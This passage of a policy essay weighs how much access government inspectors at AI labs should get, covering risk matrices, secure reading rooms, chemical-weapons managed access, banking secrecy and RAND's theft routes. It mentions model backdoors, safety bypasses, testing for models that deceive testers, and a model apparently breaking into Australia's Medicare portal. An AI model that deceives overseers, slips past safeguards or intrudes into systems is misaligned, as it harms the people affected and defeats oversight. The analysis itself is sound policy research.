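Government employees can also be careless with security. In July 2025 a staffer at the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting office, accidentally leaked access to at least 52 of xAI's internal models, according to AI Frontiers. The staffer was not an inspector.

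A more basic problem with the comparison is that inspectors may see more than most employees do. A penetration tester usually comes for one job and leaves. An inspector who follows problems across the company for years is more like a head of security, and very few people at a lab have access that broad. Supporters therefore need to show that the inspector's work justifies it.

Inspectors could do some of their work with narrower access. To shorten the delay over Medicare, an official would have needed incident reports, the logs behind them and conversations with the security team, but would not have needed to copy the weights or know the model's architecture. Leaking even this smaller set of files would be dangerous, because OpenAI's report described a hole in a government server a month before the server's owners heard about it, and a spy who read the report could have used the hole first.

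An inspector needs extensive information to judge whether a model deceives its testers, including details of the model's training. An inspector who could also read incident files and security plans would be one of the best-informed people in the company, so comparing them with a contractor or a new hire badly understates the risk.

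## The case for tightly controlled access

A third group thinks the debate over how dangerous inspectors are overlooks that the danger depends on what they can access and how. For example, an official who reads incident reports at a desk in the lab cannot easily steal the model weights if their accounts give no access to the weights. Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024) argue more generally in *Position Paper* that an AI system's risks and benefits depend heavily on what access people get and who gets it. They add that the effects of different kinds of access are poorly understood. Three groups of researchers have since worked on that problem, though all three focused mainly on private evaluators or auditors.

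### Which kinds of access are most dangerous

The most detailed attempt is *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank. It reports the work of a taskforce that held three online workshops between October and December 2025. The workshops drew on 39 experts, including AI engineers, evaluators, security specialists and policy researchers, some of them from government and the labs. Google supported the project. The paper does not cover access by government regulators or law enforcement, so applying it to inspectors goes beyond its scope.

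*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes three access levels. At AL1, an evaluator has black-box access and basic documentation. At AL2, or grey-box access, the evaluator also sees some of the model's workings, such as the probabilities it gives to possible next words, and may retrain it on new data. AL3 combines white-box access with extensive documents about how the lab built the model.

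The taskforce identified seven risks. Model theft includes copying the weights and questioning a model systematically enough to train an imitation on its answers. Capability reconstruction means learning enough about a lab's methods to build something similar. Model manipulation means altering the model, perhaps by planting a backdoor, while a safety bypass gets round its safeguards without changing it. The other three are accidental exposure, stolen login credentials, and access that stays open after the work ends. Hurel and colleagues also rate weaponisation, the use of a model to cause harm, although they treat it as a possible outcome of these risks.

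Their matrix rates how much each type of access would help with each risk. A high rating means an attack would be much harder without the access. Medium means the access helps but is not the main route, and low means it contributes only indirectly. A dash marks a combination they considered not applicable.

| Type of access | Theft | Reconstruction | Manipulation | Safety bypass | Weaponisation | Accidental exposure | Stolen credentials | Lingering access |
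|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions and answers | Medium | Low | – | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Reading model internals | High | Medium | – | Medium | Medium | High | Medium | – |
| Changing model internals | Medium | – | High | High | High | Medium | Medium | High |
| System settings | – | – | Low | Medium | – | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Training data | – | High | Medium | Low | Medium | High | Medium | – |
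| Evaluation data and results | – | Medium | Low | Medium | Low | High | Medium | – |
| Connected tools and software | – | – | – | Medium | – | – | – | High |
| Computing infrastructure | Medium | Low | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium | High | High |

Hurel and colleagues give the most high-risk ratings to permission to change a model's internals. An inspector would rarely need it except to test whether retraining brings out a hidden ability, and the lab could set aside a separate copy of the model for that test. They also rate access to training data as high risk for reconstruction because the data comes with the lab's methods, which they call the blueprint. An inspector checking a model for deception may need some of the same material. Hurel and colleagues consider questioning the model and seeing evaluation results the least risky overall, though access to system settings looks safer still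 by their own ratings.

The ratings are tentative. They rest on expert opinion, published research and known incidents, and some of the threats are theoretical. They also measure how useful a type of access would be to an attacker, not how often attacks happen. A bigger gap for inspectors is that the matrix covers only models, their data and the systems around them. It omits conversations with staff, general incident files and the security team's list of unfixed weaknesses. Inspectors may use these most, and a spy could do a lot of damage with them.

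Hurel and colleagues also propose controls for most of the risks. To guard against theft, a lab would keep the weights in protected hardware that allows no exports, and the lab and the evaluator would jointly review session logs, screen personnel and agree on when to destroy data. To guard against reconstruction, the lab would divide its systems into compartments and approve access only where the evaluator needs it. Hardware security keys would make stolen passwords less useful, and accounts would expire automatically. They list no control for model manipulation, which is odd given the ratings for changing a model's internals.

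The paper assigns all the technical controls to developers. It makes developers and evaluators jointly responsible for nearly all the procedures and every contract term, and it gives evaluators sole responsibility for none of the controls. This would be harder to arrange with a government. A lab can refuse a contractor who fails its screening or won't sign its terms, but it may have no right to refuse an official. The joint controls would therefore have to go into a law or a formal agreement with the agency.

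### How much access an audit needs

Two papers from January 2026 give different answers to this question, mainly because they cover different kinds of audit. Charnock and colleagues ask what an evaluator needs to find dangerous abilities in a single model, while Brundage and colleagues ask what an auditor needs to judge a whole company. The papers share two authors, so any agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between independent papers would be.

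Charnock and colleagues consider AL2 "clearly within reach" because they think it unlikely to pose significant security risks. Existing safeguards, such as confidentiality agreements and interfaces that keep the weights on the lab's servers, could probably handle the remaining risks. Some labs had already offered evaluators parts of AL2, such as the ability to retrain a model, but Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator who had tried white-box access on a closed model. Outside testers also had only about a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, while the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations. More access of one kind does not always make up for less of another. For example, a hidden backdoor may be very hard to find from a model's answers, even with the full training data.

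Brundage and colleagues link the confidence an audit can give to the access auditors get. An audit at the lowest of their four levels typically takes a few weeks, relies heavily on what the company tells the auditor, and costs roughly $300,000 to $600,000. It can find glaring gaps between a lab's policies and its documents. An audit at the next level takes months and might cost $1 million or more. Auditors get grey-box access, interview staff in several departments, and see incident records and accounts of how the lab used its computing power. They can catch sloppy safety work and selective reporting of test results, but would probably miss a secret training run.

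At the third level, auditors stay for years with white-box access to every model and may examine any decision. The fourth adds unannounced inspections and tamper-evident records, and is meant to provide the confidence an arms-control treaty would need. Either level could cost several million dollars a year. Brundage and colleagues recommend the lowest level for frontier AI in general and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced labs.

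So neither paper asks labs to adopt white-box access as standard now. But an inspector who stays for years and follows problems across the company is much closer to Brundage and colleagues' third level than to anything Charnock and colleagues describe. Controls on model access would not settle how much of the company such an inspector should see.

### Secure reading rooms

Labs have reason to worry that a model will leak once they share it. In February 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and the full weights soon appeared on a public file-sharing network. Volkov, Schroeder de Witt and Ladish describe a similar leak in January 2024 of a model from Mistral, a French AI company. Mistral had shared the model with a few other companies, and an employee of one of them reportedly leaked it. Neither case involved an audit, but auditors with their own copy of the weights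 could leak them in the same way.

Volkov and colleagues suggest adopting the kind of secure reading room that intelligence agencies and the nuclear industry use. Visitors hand over their phones before they enter. The room blocks sound and radio signals, guards control the door, and staff check for devices left behind. Inside, an auditor could have full access to a model without being able to take it out of the room. A cheaper option is a locked-down laptop with no ports or printer that connects only to the lab's own systems.

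These measures work because they leave the inspector with little more than a screen and a keyboard. If a model's weights fill one terabyte (a trillion bytes), someone copying them by hand at ten bytes a second would need more than 3,000 years. But an inspector can remember an idea, so reading rooms protect weights much better than they protect algorithmic insights, whatever clearances the inspectors hold. Reading rooms also leave open many of the dozens of routes RAND has documented for stealing weights, since most of those routes do not depend on an inspector.

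Volkov and colleagues say they do not know whether working in such a room would slow an auditor by 20% or by a factor of ten. To protect ideas as well as files, a lab would have to limit what the inspector sees inside the room. Chemical weapons inspections have detailed rules for this.

### How chemical weapons inspectors protect secrets

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 bans chemical weapons and lets international inspectors check that its members comply. Chemical companies and armed forces have secrets unrelated to banned weapons, so the negotiators needed a way to let inspectors in without exposing everything. The rules are most explicit for a "challenge" inspection, which one member can request at any suspicious site on another member's territory, even one the host never declared, as the Center for Nonproliferation Studies explains.

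The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, reproduced on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, requires the host to give inspectors access within 108 hours of their arrival in the country. Under what is called managed access, the host may negotiate how much they see in each place. It may remove sensitive papers, log off computers and cover equipment with shrouds. It may also limit chemical tests to whether a sample contains banned or closely related substances, so that the results do not reveal a company's other formulas.

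If a site has too many sensitive buildings to open them all, the host can ask inspectors to choose a certain number to enter. The same method works for rooms inside a building. Because the inspectors choose, the host cannot show them only the harmless ones, and anyone hiding something risks discovery.

In return, the host must allow the greatest possible access, subject to constitutional limits on searches and to the protection of property and national security. It may not use those protections to hide a violation. Whenever it withholds something, it must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that the place or object is unrelated to the suspected violation. For example, it might lift part of a shroud or let inspectors look into a room from the doorway.

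The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which employs the inspectors, has a separate *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information* that covers what happens to the information afterwards. The OPCW must request only the information it needs and take as little confidential material from a site as possible. It may leave plans and photographs locked up at the site. Staff sign secrecy agreements that last until five years after they leave. According to the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention*, the annexes bind members as firmly as the treaty's articles do.

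These detailed rules are a useful model, but as of 2021 no member had ever requested a challenge inspection, so nobody had seen how the rules would work against a government determined to cheat. Chemical inspectors also have an easier question to answer, because they can test whether a sample contains a nerve agent, while no comparable test shows whether a model would deceive its users. Managed access should work best at an AI lab when the inspector is checking a specific fact.

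### Checking a training run

Suppose a lab tells the government that over 90 days it trained one large model on a cluster of 100,000 chips and did no other large training run there. An inspector wants to check this without learning how the lab designs its models. The example is invented, but most of its safeguards come from the proposals above.

The inspector and the lab first agree on the question and the types of query the inspector may run. The inspector then leaves their phone outside and uses a terminal in the lab's office. The terminal has no internet connection or usable ports. The inspector's account works for five days and shows when each job ran, how many chips it used and which team owned it. It does not show source code, training data or weights.

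Running 100,000 chips for 90 days gives 216 million chip-hours. The lab's records assign 130 million to the declared training run, 60 million to serving customers, 14 million to small experiments, and 12 million to repairs and idle time. These add up to 216 million, but the lab could still have recorded a secret training run as work for customers. The inspector therefore checks the total against electricity bills and chip purchases, which would be harder to falsify, and then takes a random sample.

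The inspector's chance of finding a hidden run depends heavily on the sampling method. Suppose the lab hid a second run that used 10 million chip-hours and is one of 2,000 jobs on the list. If the inspector picks 50 jobs at random, the chance of including the hidden run is 2.5%. If the inspector instead picks 50 chip-hours at random and asks which job was using the chip each time, the chance rises to about 91%, because a large job makes up a much bigger share of the chip-hours than of the job list.

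The lab has to show what the computers were doing during each job in the sample. A model serving customers normally keeps the same weights, while a training run repeatedly saves new versions. The lab could show the date, size and digital fingerprint of each saved file. The fingerprint is a short code that changes if the file changes. The inspector could then see, without opening the files, whether the model was changing.

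The terminal records every query and result. The full log stays locked at the lab, and the agency keeps only a cryptographic hash of it, which lets the agency detect later tampering without storing the lab's records. The inspector writes a brief finding that the records support the claim, contradict it or do not settle it. The lab can ask for unrelated secrets to be removed from the finding but cannot change its conclusion. The inspector then leaves with the finding, and the account expires.

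The inspector would still learn how much computing power the lab spent on its new model and when training finished, which would interest a competitor or a stock trader. But the inspector could not copy the weights and would learn little about the training method. The matrix gives computing infrastructure two high risk ratings, for stolen credentials and lingering access. Both risks are much smaller here, because a thief with this login would see only a list of jobs and would lose access within five days.

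### What the lab could still hide

One objection is that the lab built the terminal and decides what appears on it. Suppose three of the 50 chip-hours belong to a project the lab refuses to discuss because it involves a valuable new technique. That project might also be the secret training run.

Under the treaty's approach, the lab may protect the technique but must then offer another way to settle the question. It could let one inspector see the project's records in person, which the treaty permits in exceptional cases, or ask an expert whom both sides trust to confirm how large the project was. If the lab refuses every reasonable option, the inspector should not report the claim as verified. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors draw a negative conclusion when a company withholds access without good reason, as financial auditors already do, and that an independent body settle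 disputes. A law would also need to set a deadline for negotiating access, or the lab could prolong the talks until the finding no longer mattered.

This is a good reply when the inspector knows that the lab is withholding something. A shroud at a chemical plant shows that something is underneath, but a job deleted from the lab's records leaves no such sign, and random sampling cannot select it. Electricity bills might reveal that chips listed as idle were busy, but they would not help if the lab had rented computers elsewhere under another name. Brundage and colleagues think that auditors could detect most large secret runs only at their third level, with reliable accounting of all the lab's computing power, which they expect no earlier than 2027. Even then, a company that had tampered with the monitoring system might still hide such a run.

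Brundage and colleagues would therefore also protect whistleblowers and pay rewards for information. Placing inspectors on site helps, since employees may find it easier to speak to an inspector they see every week than to write to a government office. That advantage disappears if the lab confines inspectors to a reading room and escorts them to the door.

Hurel and colleagues want labs and evaluators to review session logs, which would help them catch an inspector who was collecting secrets for someone else. But the lab would also learn from the logs what the inspector suspects. Brundage and colleagues want test environments in which the company cannot observe or influence an auditor's work. One compromise would be to approve types of query in advance and withhold the log from the lab until the inspection ends, while an independent security officer watches for misuse.

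Technology may eventually make such compromises easier. Researchers have tested secure enclaves, protected areas of a chip that can keep each side's material hidden from the other, with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute. According to Brundage and colleagues, the tests covered only small systems not in commercial use. Charnock and colleagues say such privacy tools must become more efficient before labs can rely on them at scale.

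Tight control also makes it harder to discover a problem that nobody thought to ask about. The inspector in the example could have confirmed the chips and dates of a training run without learning that the model had broken into Australia's Medicare portal, because the approved queries covered nothing else. Copying the treaty's confidentiality rules word for word would make this worse. OPCW inspectors may not record information they come across by chance if it is unrelated to compliance, and they may not pass what they learn to anyone outside the organisation's secretariat. Under the same rules, an AI inspector who heard about the Medicare breach by chance could not have written it down or warned the Australians. The rules would need an exception for serious dangers outside the inspector's original question.

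## The case that secrecy rules are the greater danger

The fourth camp fears that rules meant to stop leaks could do more harm than the leaks, by hiding a dangerous flaw from the people it puts at risk. Secrecy also makes it hard for outsiders to judge whether the inspectors are doing their job. Most of the evidence comes from banking, where examiners have worked under strict confidentiality for decades.

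### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank failed on 10 March 2023, after depositors rushed to withdraw their money. The Federal Reserve, which supervised the bank, normally keeps examination findings secret, but seven weeks after the failure it published a review of its own work that included findings from the bank's confidential file.

The Federal Reserve disclosed that Silicon Valley Bank ended 2022 with 31 open findings, meaning problems that supervisors were not yet satisfied it had fixed. The bank also had 31 on the day it collapsed, about three times as many as similar banks, according to Blockworks' *Supervision Board Says Fed Dropped the Ball on SVB Oversight*. If these were the same 31, all had been open for at least ten weeks. Supervisors had already told the bank in November 2021, 16 months before it failed, that it was badly prepared for a loss of deposits.

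The Federal Reserve (2023) blamed the bank's managers first, but also concluded that its own supervisors had underestimated the bank's weaknesses and been too slow to make it fix the ones they found. Investors could already see large paper losses on bonds in the bank's public accounts, but they could not see that officials had been asking the bank to fix problems for more than a year. Secrecy therefore probably hid the supervisors' slowness more than the bank's condition.

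Publishing the findings in 2022 might have forced the bank to act, or it might have started the run sooner. AI labs have no depositors, so one of the main reasons for secrecy in banking is weaker for them. But a published finding about a lab's security could show an attacker where to break in.

### The Segarra recordings

Carmen Segarra, a lawyer, joined the Federal Reserve Bank of New York in October 2011 as an examiner stationed at Goldman Sachs. The New York Fed dismissed her in May 2012. She had secretly recorded about 46 hours of meetings and conversations. In September 2014, the news organisation ProPublica and the radio programme This American Life released excerpts.

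In one recording, Michael Silva, who led the Fed's team at Goldman, called a deal between Goldman and the Spanish bank Santander "legal but shady". His team then questioned Goldman about it fairly gently. Afterwards, a colleague suggested reassuring Goldman that the team's questions were not criticism, so that it would keep telling them about such deals. In another recording, Silva pressed Segarra to soften her conclusion that Goldman had no proper company-wide policy on conflicts of interest. She refused and lost her job soon afterwards.

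The New York Fed rejected the allegations about the integrity of its supervision and said it based personnel decisions on performance. Goldman said it did have a conflicts policy. Segarra had sued in 2013, claiming the Fed had punished her for her findings. A federal judge dismissed the case in April 2014 because the law she relied on protected reports of possible violations of a law or regulation, and the guidance she accused Goldman of ignoring was only advisory. An appeals court upheld the dismissal in 2015. Neither court decided whether her account was true.

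Journalists chose the excerpts from many hours of tape, so they may not be typical. But a confidential review that the New York Fed commissioned in 2009 from David Beim of Columbia Business School also found that Fed staff deferred too much to banks and were afraid to speak up. This evidence doesn't prove that secrecy made the examiners timid, but under the secrecy rules, the public could test the Fed's account of its own supervision only because a dismissed employee broke them.

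In *The Curse of Confidential Supervisory Information* (2019), Peter Conti-Brown, a legal scholar at the University of Pennsylvania, argues that bank supervision's secrecy rules cover far too much and keep the public from holding supervisors to account. An AI inspectorate that copied those rules would have the same weakness, without the long record of visible failures that helps the public judge bank supervisors.

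### The unpublished AI framework

The US government has kept most of its AI review programme secret, including the voluntary framework that President Trump's June order called for. The order required secrecy for the tests used to decide which models are powerful enough to count, but not for the framework.

On 3 August a White House official said the framework was complete. When asked about its contents, the official said the government did not have to "broadcast" something to everyone just because it was unclassified, according to the *Complaint* (2026) filed by Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that sued to obtain the text. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would get the details. Axios expected the document to contain rules on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property. If it does, the public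 cannot check how the government has promised to protect the labs' secrets, let alone what it does with them.

Some of the framework's contents leaked. People briefed at the White House told Axios that it covers closed models, which developers do not release for others to download, if they have state-of-the-art abilities and pose national-security risks, but that it does not clearly define "state of the art" (*Inside Trump's AI framework*, 2026). Tucker's *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Defense One, 2026) reported that lawmakers were attacking the administration's approach as "ad-hoc". On 13 October, Conner still listed as open questions which models the framework covers, who has seen it, and whether it rules out sharing models with foreign governments.

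In September, more than two dozen organisations from the left and right asked for the text of the White House AI framework to be published (Gold, 2026). The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation wrote, "If only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work" (Fortune, 2026). Secrecy may also hurt the programme itself. People in the industry told Semafor that companies that officials have not briefed may decline to join because they know so little about it.

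Protect Democracy's lawsuit has produced little so far. The first release ran to 132 pages, nearly all of them blanked out (Marcus, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, 2026). Then, on 30 October, officials withheld all 30 records they had found in response to a narrower request (Bot Mutiny, *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records*, 2026). One was the framework, a seven-page document dated 31 July. Another 28 were messages telling labs which "trusted partners" could use a model before its release. Officials argued that the partners' names came from the labs' confidential customer lists.

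Officials gave several grounds for withholding the framework itself, including that disclosure could do "grave damage to national security". This is hard to reconcile with the August statement, because the national-security exemption they cited applies only to properly classified information. They may have classified the document later, or classified only parts of it. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on their arguments.

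The case for keeping the tests secret is stronger than the case for keeping the rules secret. TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* reports that the White House has argued that parts of the evaluation must stay secret and that some tests may contain classified information. Semafor's column *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* adds that early access mainly gives the government a head start on new hacking abilities, which it would want to keep private anyway. Publishing the exact questions would also let a developer train a model to pass the tests. These reasons don't justify keeping the public from knowing which models are subject to review or what a company can do if it disagrees with the result.

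The framework governs model reviews, so it is only indirect evidence about inspectors. But inspectors would collect material far more sensitive than the seven-page framework, and a government that withholds the framework seems unlikely to publish much of what inspectors find unless a law requires it.

### Ways to make findings public

The simplest remedy is to publish summaries that leave out technical details. AP cites the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which crash-tests vehicles and publishes the results. In August, members of Congress began asking why CAISSI no longer published its reports on AI models. For the framework, Tech Policy Press suggests keeping the detailed tests classified but publishing a threshold, based on computing power or ability, so that developers know whether the government will review their model.

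An inspectorate's summary might state that a lab has four serious security findings open, the oldest for nine months, without describing any of them. This would put pressure on the lab and its inspectors, though a count can mislead if one inspector records every small fault and another combines several into one finding.

The government could delay the release of details that are only temporarily dangerous. The Federal Reserve already waits about two years before naming banks that borrow from its emergency lending window. Two years would be too long for AI, since a lab might have replaced the model several times by then. Security researchers commonly give a software company 90 days to repair a flaw before describing it publicly. In the Medicare case, the public could have learned the details once the Australian agency had taken the portal offline. A fixed delay protects the public from a lab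 that never finishes its repairs, but the government would need a way to extend it when publication would still endanger people.

An inspector general, who investigates an agency from within but with some independence from its leaders, could check the inspectors' work. The Federal Reserve's inspector general showed the value of this after Silicon Valley Bank failed. Michael Barr, who led the Fed's own review, was its head of supervision when the bank collapsed. His review partly blamed looser rules and a less assertive approach to supervision under his predecessor. The inspector general's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) appeared five months later. According to the law firm Davis Polk, it criticised supervisory staff more heavily, did not blame the predecessor's approach, and gave the looser rules a much smaller role. The public therefore got a second explanation from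 someone with less reason to defend the current leadership.

A president can remove most inspectors general, and Trump dismissed about 17 of them in January 2025. An inspector general for AI would be little help against an administration that wanted to suppress a finding unless the office had stronger protection from removal or also reported to Congress.

### Inspectors who see wrongdoing

An inspector whose superiors ignore a hazard needs someone else to tell. The Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 protects most federal employees who report lawbreaking, gross mismanagement or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. It covers disclosures to the press too, unless a statute specifically forbids them or a presidential order requires secrecy for defence or foreign policy. Even then, the Act protects disclosures to an inspector general or to the Office of Special Counsel,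 which handles federal whistleblower cases. A strict secrecy statute for AI inspectors would therefore probably leave these official channels open but remove protection from an inspector who went to a newspaper after they had failed.

Segarra's case suggests another gap that a new law should avoid. Her claim failed because she had accused Goldman of ignoring guidance rather than a law, and much of what matters for AI safety is covered only by guidance or a company's own promises. There may be no law, for example, that requires a lab to fix a model that deceives its testers. If inspectors were protected only when they reported illegal acts, the protection would miss many of the hazards they are there to find, so a new law should also cover reports of serious danger.

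The best-known federal bill on the subject, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, deals with a lab's own workers. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 with sponsors from both parties. It would forbid AI companies to retaliate against employees and contractors who report security flaws, violations of law or a failure to respond to a serious danger. Victims of retaliation could complain to the Labor Department and later go to court, and could win reinstatement and double back pay. The bill does not appear to have passed either chamber. If it is still pending when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and have to be reintroduced. Lau and colleagues report that the Democrats who take control that month have promised to investigate AI companies, which may improve the bill's chances.

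The bill would do little for an inspector who wanted to speak out. But it would make an inspector's job easier, because engineers who know the company cannot lawfully fire them have less reason to keep quiet.

### Whether publicity would make labs less candid

Defenders of banking secrecy reply that people stop talking freely when their words may become public. A federal appeals court in Washington accepted this argument in 1992, reasoning that supervision is an informal and more or less continuous conversation that works only if banks can be frank. Edward Prescott, then an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, makes a related argument in *Should Bank Supervisors Disclose Information About Their Banks?* (2008). Supervisors rely partly on what a bank tells them about itself, he argues, and the bank has a reason to make its reports look better if bad news will reach investors.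 Publication could therefore leave the supervisor knowing less.

An AI lab would probably react the same way. Its lawyers might sit in on every meeting with the inspector, and staff might stop writing down their doubts. Resident inspectors would then lose much of their advantage over visiting auditors.

But the Segarra recordings show that valuing candour can also weaken oversight. The examiner who wanted to reassure Goldman was worried about losing the bank's cooperation, and that worry made the team less willing to criticise. Inspectors with a legal right to logs, incident files and computing records can also check much of what they hear without relying on goodwill. Publicity after an accident need not stop a company from cooperating either. Protect Democracy points out that within about six weeks of the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI had published a 37-page technical report and the evaluators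 it invited in had published their own analysis. However, OpenAI could hardly have kept that attack quiet, so its openness is weaker evidence of how a lab would treat a problem that only an inspector knew about.

The candour argument justifies secrecy for conversations and early suspicions much better than for confirmed accidents or problems a lab has failed to fix. A law could permanently protect conversations and early suspicions, and require an agency to announce, without technical details, any serious finding still open after six months. Under such a rule, the public would have heard in May 2022, ten months before Silicon Valley Bank failed, that the bank had not fixed its planning for a loss of deposits.

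## What an inspector could leak or steal, and how

RAND has studied how attackers obtain two of a lab's most valuable secrets, its model weights and its algorithmic insights. This research covers hackers, spies and employees, so applying it to government inspectors takes some inference.

### RAND's five levels

RAND (2024) sorted attackers into five levels by the people, time and money they could put into a single operation. For each, it defined a security level, a set of defences that would probably stop such an attacker. For level 5, it claimed only that the defences could plausibly stop most attacks.

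| Level | People | Time | Budget | Typical attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One person with limited skills | Several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers |
| 2 | One capable professional | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| 3 | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, insiders |
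| 4 | 100 specialists | A year | Up to $10 million | Leading state-backed hackers, many intelligence agencies |
| 5 | 1,000 specialists with skills years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | The strongest states, on their highest priorities |

An insider has much less money and expertise than a criminal syndicate but starts with more access. RAND put the two at the same level because defending against either takes a similar investment. But the defenses only partly overlap, so a lab that is well protected against criminal hackers could still be vulnerable to a dishonest inspector.

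Level 3 fits an inspector who steals for personal gain. An inspector recruited by a foreign intelligence agency can also draw on that agency's money, equipment and patience, which raises the threat to level 4 or 5. A lab at level 3 might therefore catch an official who copies files for a friend's start-up but miss one who works for a foreign state.

In 2024 RAND thought nobody could yet protect an internet-connected model from the strongest states, and suggested that developing the necessary defences might take five years. If that is still true, those states may be able to get the weights without an inspector's help.

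RAND's original security scale covered only weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), also from RAND, added a separate scale for insights. A lab can aim for different levels on the two scales, such as level 4 for weights and level 2 for insights if it expects thieves to prefer the weights. But protecting insights also requires protecting the weights, because someone who has a model's weights can work out some of the techniques behind it.

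### Why ideas are easier to steal than weights

The weights of a frontier model take up terabytes of storage. Sending one terabyte (eight trillion bits) over a connection that carries 10 megabits (10 million bits) a second would take about nine days, which would give the lab time to notice. At 1,000 megabits a second, the same transfer would take just over two hours. This is why RAND recommends developing physical limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold weights.

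A training recipe may fit on a page. A 500-word page is about 3,000 bytes, which the slower connection would carry in less than three milliseconds. An inspector could also read it aloud over the phone in three or four minutes, or remember the main points.

Some insights are too large for anyone to memorise, such as a complete training system, which can run to tens of thousands of lines of code. But 50,000 lines of 40 characters each come to only two megabytes, which the slower connection would carry in less than two seconds. So although a lab can rely on slow connections to protect its weights, it cannot rely on them to protect its code.

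Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong link between how important an insight is and how hard it is to steal. Experts told them, for example, that the attention mechanism in the transformer, the design behind most current language models, could have leaked through an overheard phone call. They also cite an estimate that better algorithms halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a developer who learned a year's worth of a rival's improvements could, in principle, match the rival's model with about a third of the computing power it would otherwise need.

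Stolen weights are useful sooner than a stolen training method, and they spare the thief the cost of training. RAND put the computing cost of training at $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Using a stolen method requires chips, data and engineers, but a thief without them could sell the method to a rival lab. The rival could use it in every model it trains until the method becomes outdated or common knowledge, which may take weeks or years, depending on the idea.

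### Routes that would suit an inspector

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 ways attackers could obtain a lab's insights. They took 38 from the 2024 report and added six, five of which involve someone looking, listening or remembering. Many of the 44, such as attacking out-of-date software, need no insider, but at least eight could work through an inspector.

An inspector could leak secrets through elicitation, in which a spy starts a friendly conversation and steers it towards what they want to know. This can happen at a conference, over dinner or in an online forum. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues worry that AI researchers are vulnerable because they like to discuss their work and may not know which details are secret. An inspector might be even less sure, having had less time to learn which of a lab's techniques are already public.

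Inspectors who sit among the staff would also see screens and whiteboards unrelated to their work. In 2016 experiments at 46 companies in eight countries, white-hat hackers tried to pick up sensitive information just by looking around. They succeeded in 91% of attempts, and about half the attempts took less than 15 minutes. A lab with privacy screens and clear-desk rules might do better, but an inspector would have months or years to look.

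An inspector could use the role as cover to plant a recording device. Australian intelligence officers did something similar in 2004, when they posed as aid workers renovating government offices in East Timor and bugged the cabinet room during negotiations over oil. A spy could also hack an inspector's phone or laptop and use its microphone without the inspector knowing.

RAND's definition of bribery covers paying someone, asking them for a favour, and cultivating someone who has a grievance or a cause. In extortion, a spy often starts by persuading the target to break a minor rule, then tells them the breach was serious and threatens to report it. Strict confidentiality rules could make this easier, because an inspector who had only taken notes home might fear losing their job.

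A spy agency can also train its own agent and help them get hired. RAND considers this expensive but highly effective, and some agents begin training long before anyone chooses a target. An agent who already worked in government could apply to join the inspectorate and wait to be posted to a lab. A lab may find this harder to prevent than a spy joining its own staff, because the government would choose the inspector.

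Even an honest inspector may later take a job with a rival of the lab they inspected. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that people who leave a lab may not realise something they know is a trade secret. An inspector who had seen several labs' methods would be especially valuable to a competitor. A year's wait before taking such a job would protect ideas that go out of date quickly, but not those that stay useful for years.

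Finally, thieves look for copies that the lab protects less well than the original. Insights turn up in emails, chat logs, abandoned code and draft presentations, and would also turn up in an inspector's notes. An AI assistant that can search all of a company's code may reveal parts of it to a user whose own account cannot open them. Giving an inspector the same assistant as the staff could therefore undo limits on the inspector's access.

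### How likely experts think these routes are

RAND asked 20 experts which attacks were feasible for each of five levels of attacker. Ten attended a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 and ten took part separately. The experts rated human-intelligence attacks, in which an attacker works through people, as highly feasible at all five levels. Workshop participants consistently named these attacks as the highest-priority threat.

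This is good reason to take the threat seriously but poor evidence of how often such attacks succeed. Only three of the 20 were specialists in human-intelligence attacks, and one was an AI researcher. The 20 judged each attack as feasible or not, and RAND converted their combined answers to a five-point scale. The summary also covers very different methods. An amateur with $1,000 could get an employee to talk at a party but could hardly train an agent and get them hired.

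### Linwei Ding at Google

The best-documented theft of AI secrets by an employee is that of Linwei Ding, who joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. Between May 2022 and May 2023, he uploaded confidential files to a personal account, according to Business Today's *Ex Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology*. Prosecutors first counted more than 500 files and later more than 1,000. The files described Google's AI chips and the software that makes thousands of them work together as one supercomputer, rather than model weights.

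While still at Google, Ding became involved with one Chinese technology company and founded another, which proposed to build systems for training large models. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports that, according to prosecutors, he had an intern use his Google badge while he was in China to make it look as if he was in the office. He downloaded the stolen files to his own computer in December 2023, less than two weeks before he left Google.

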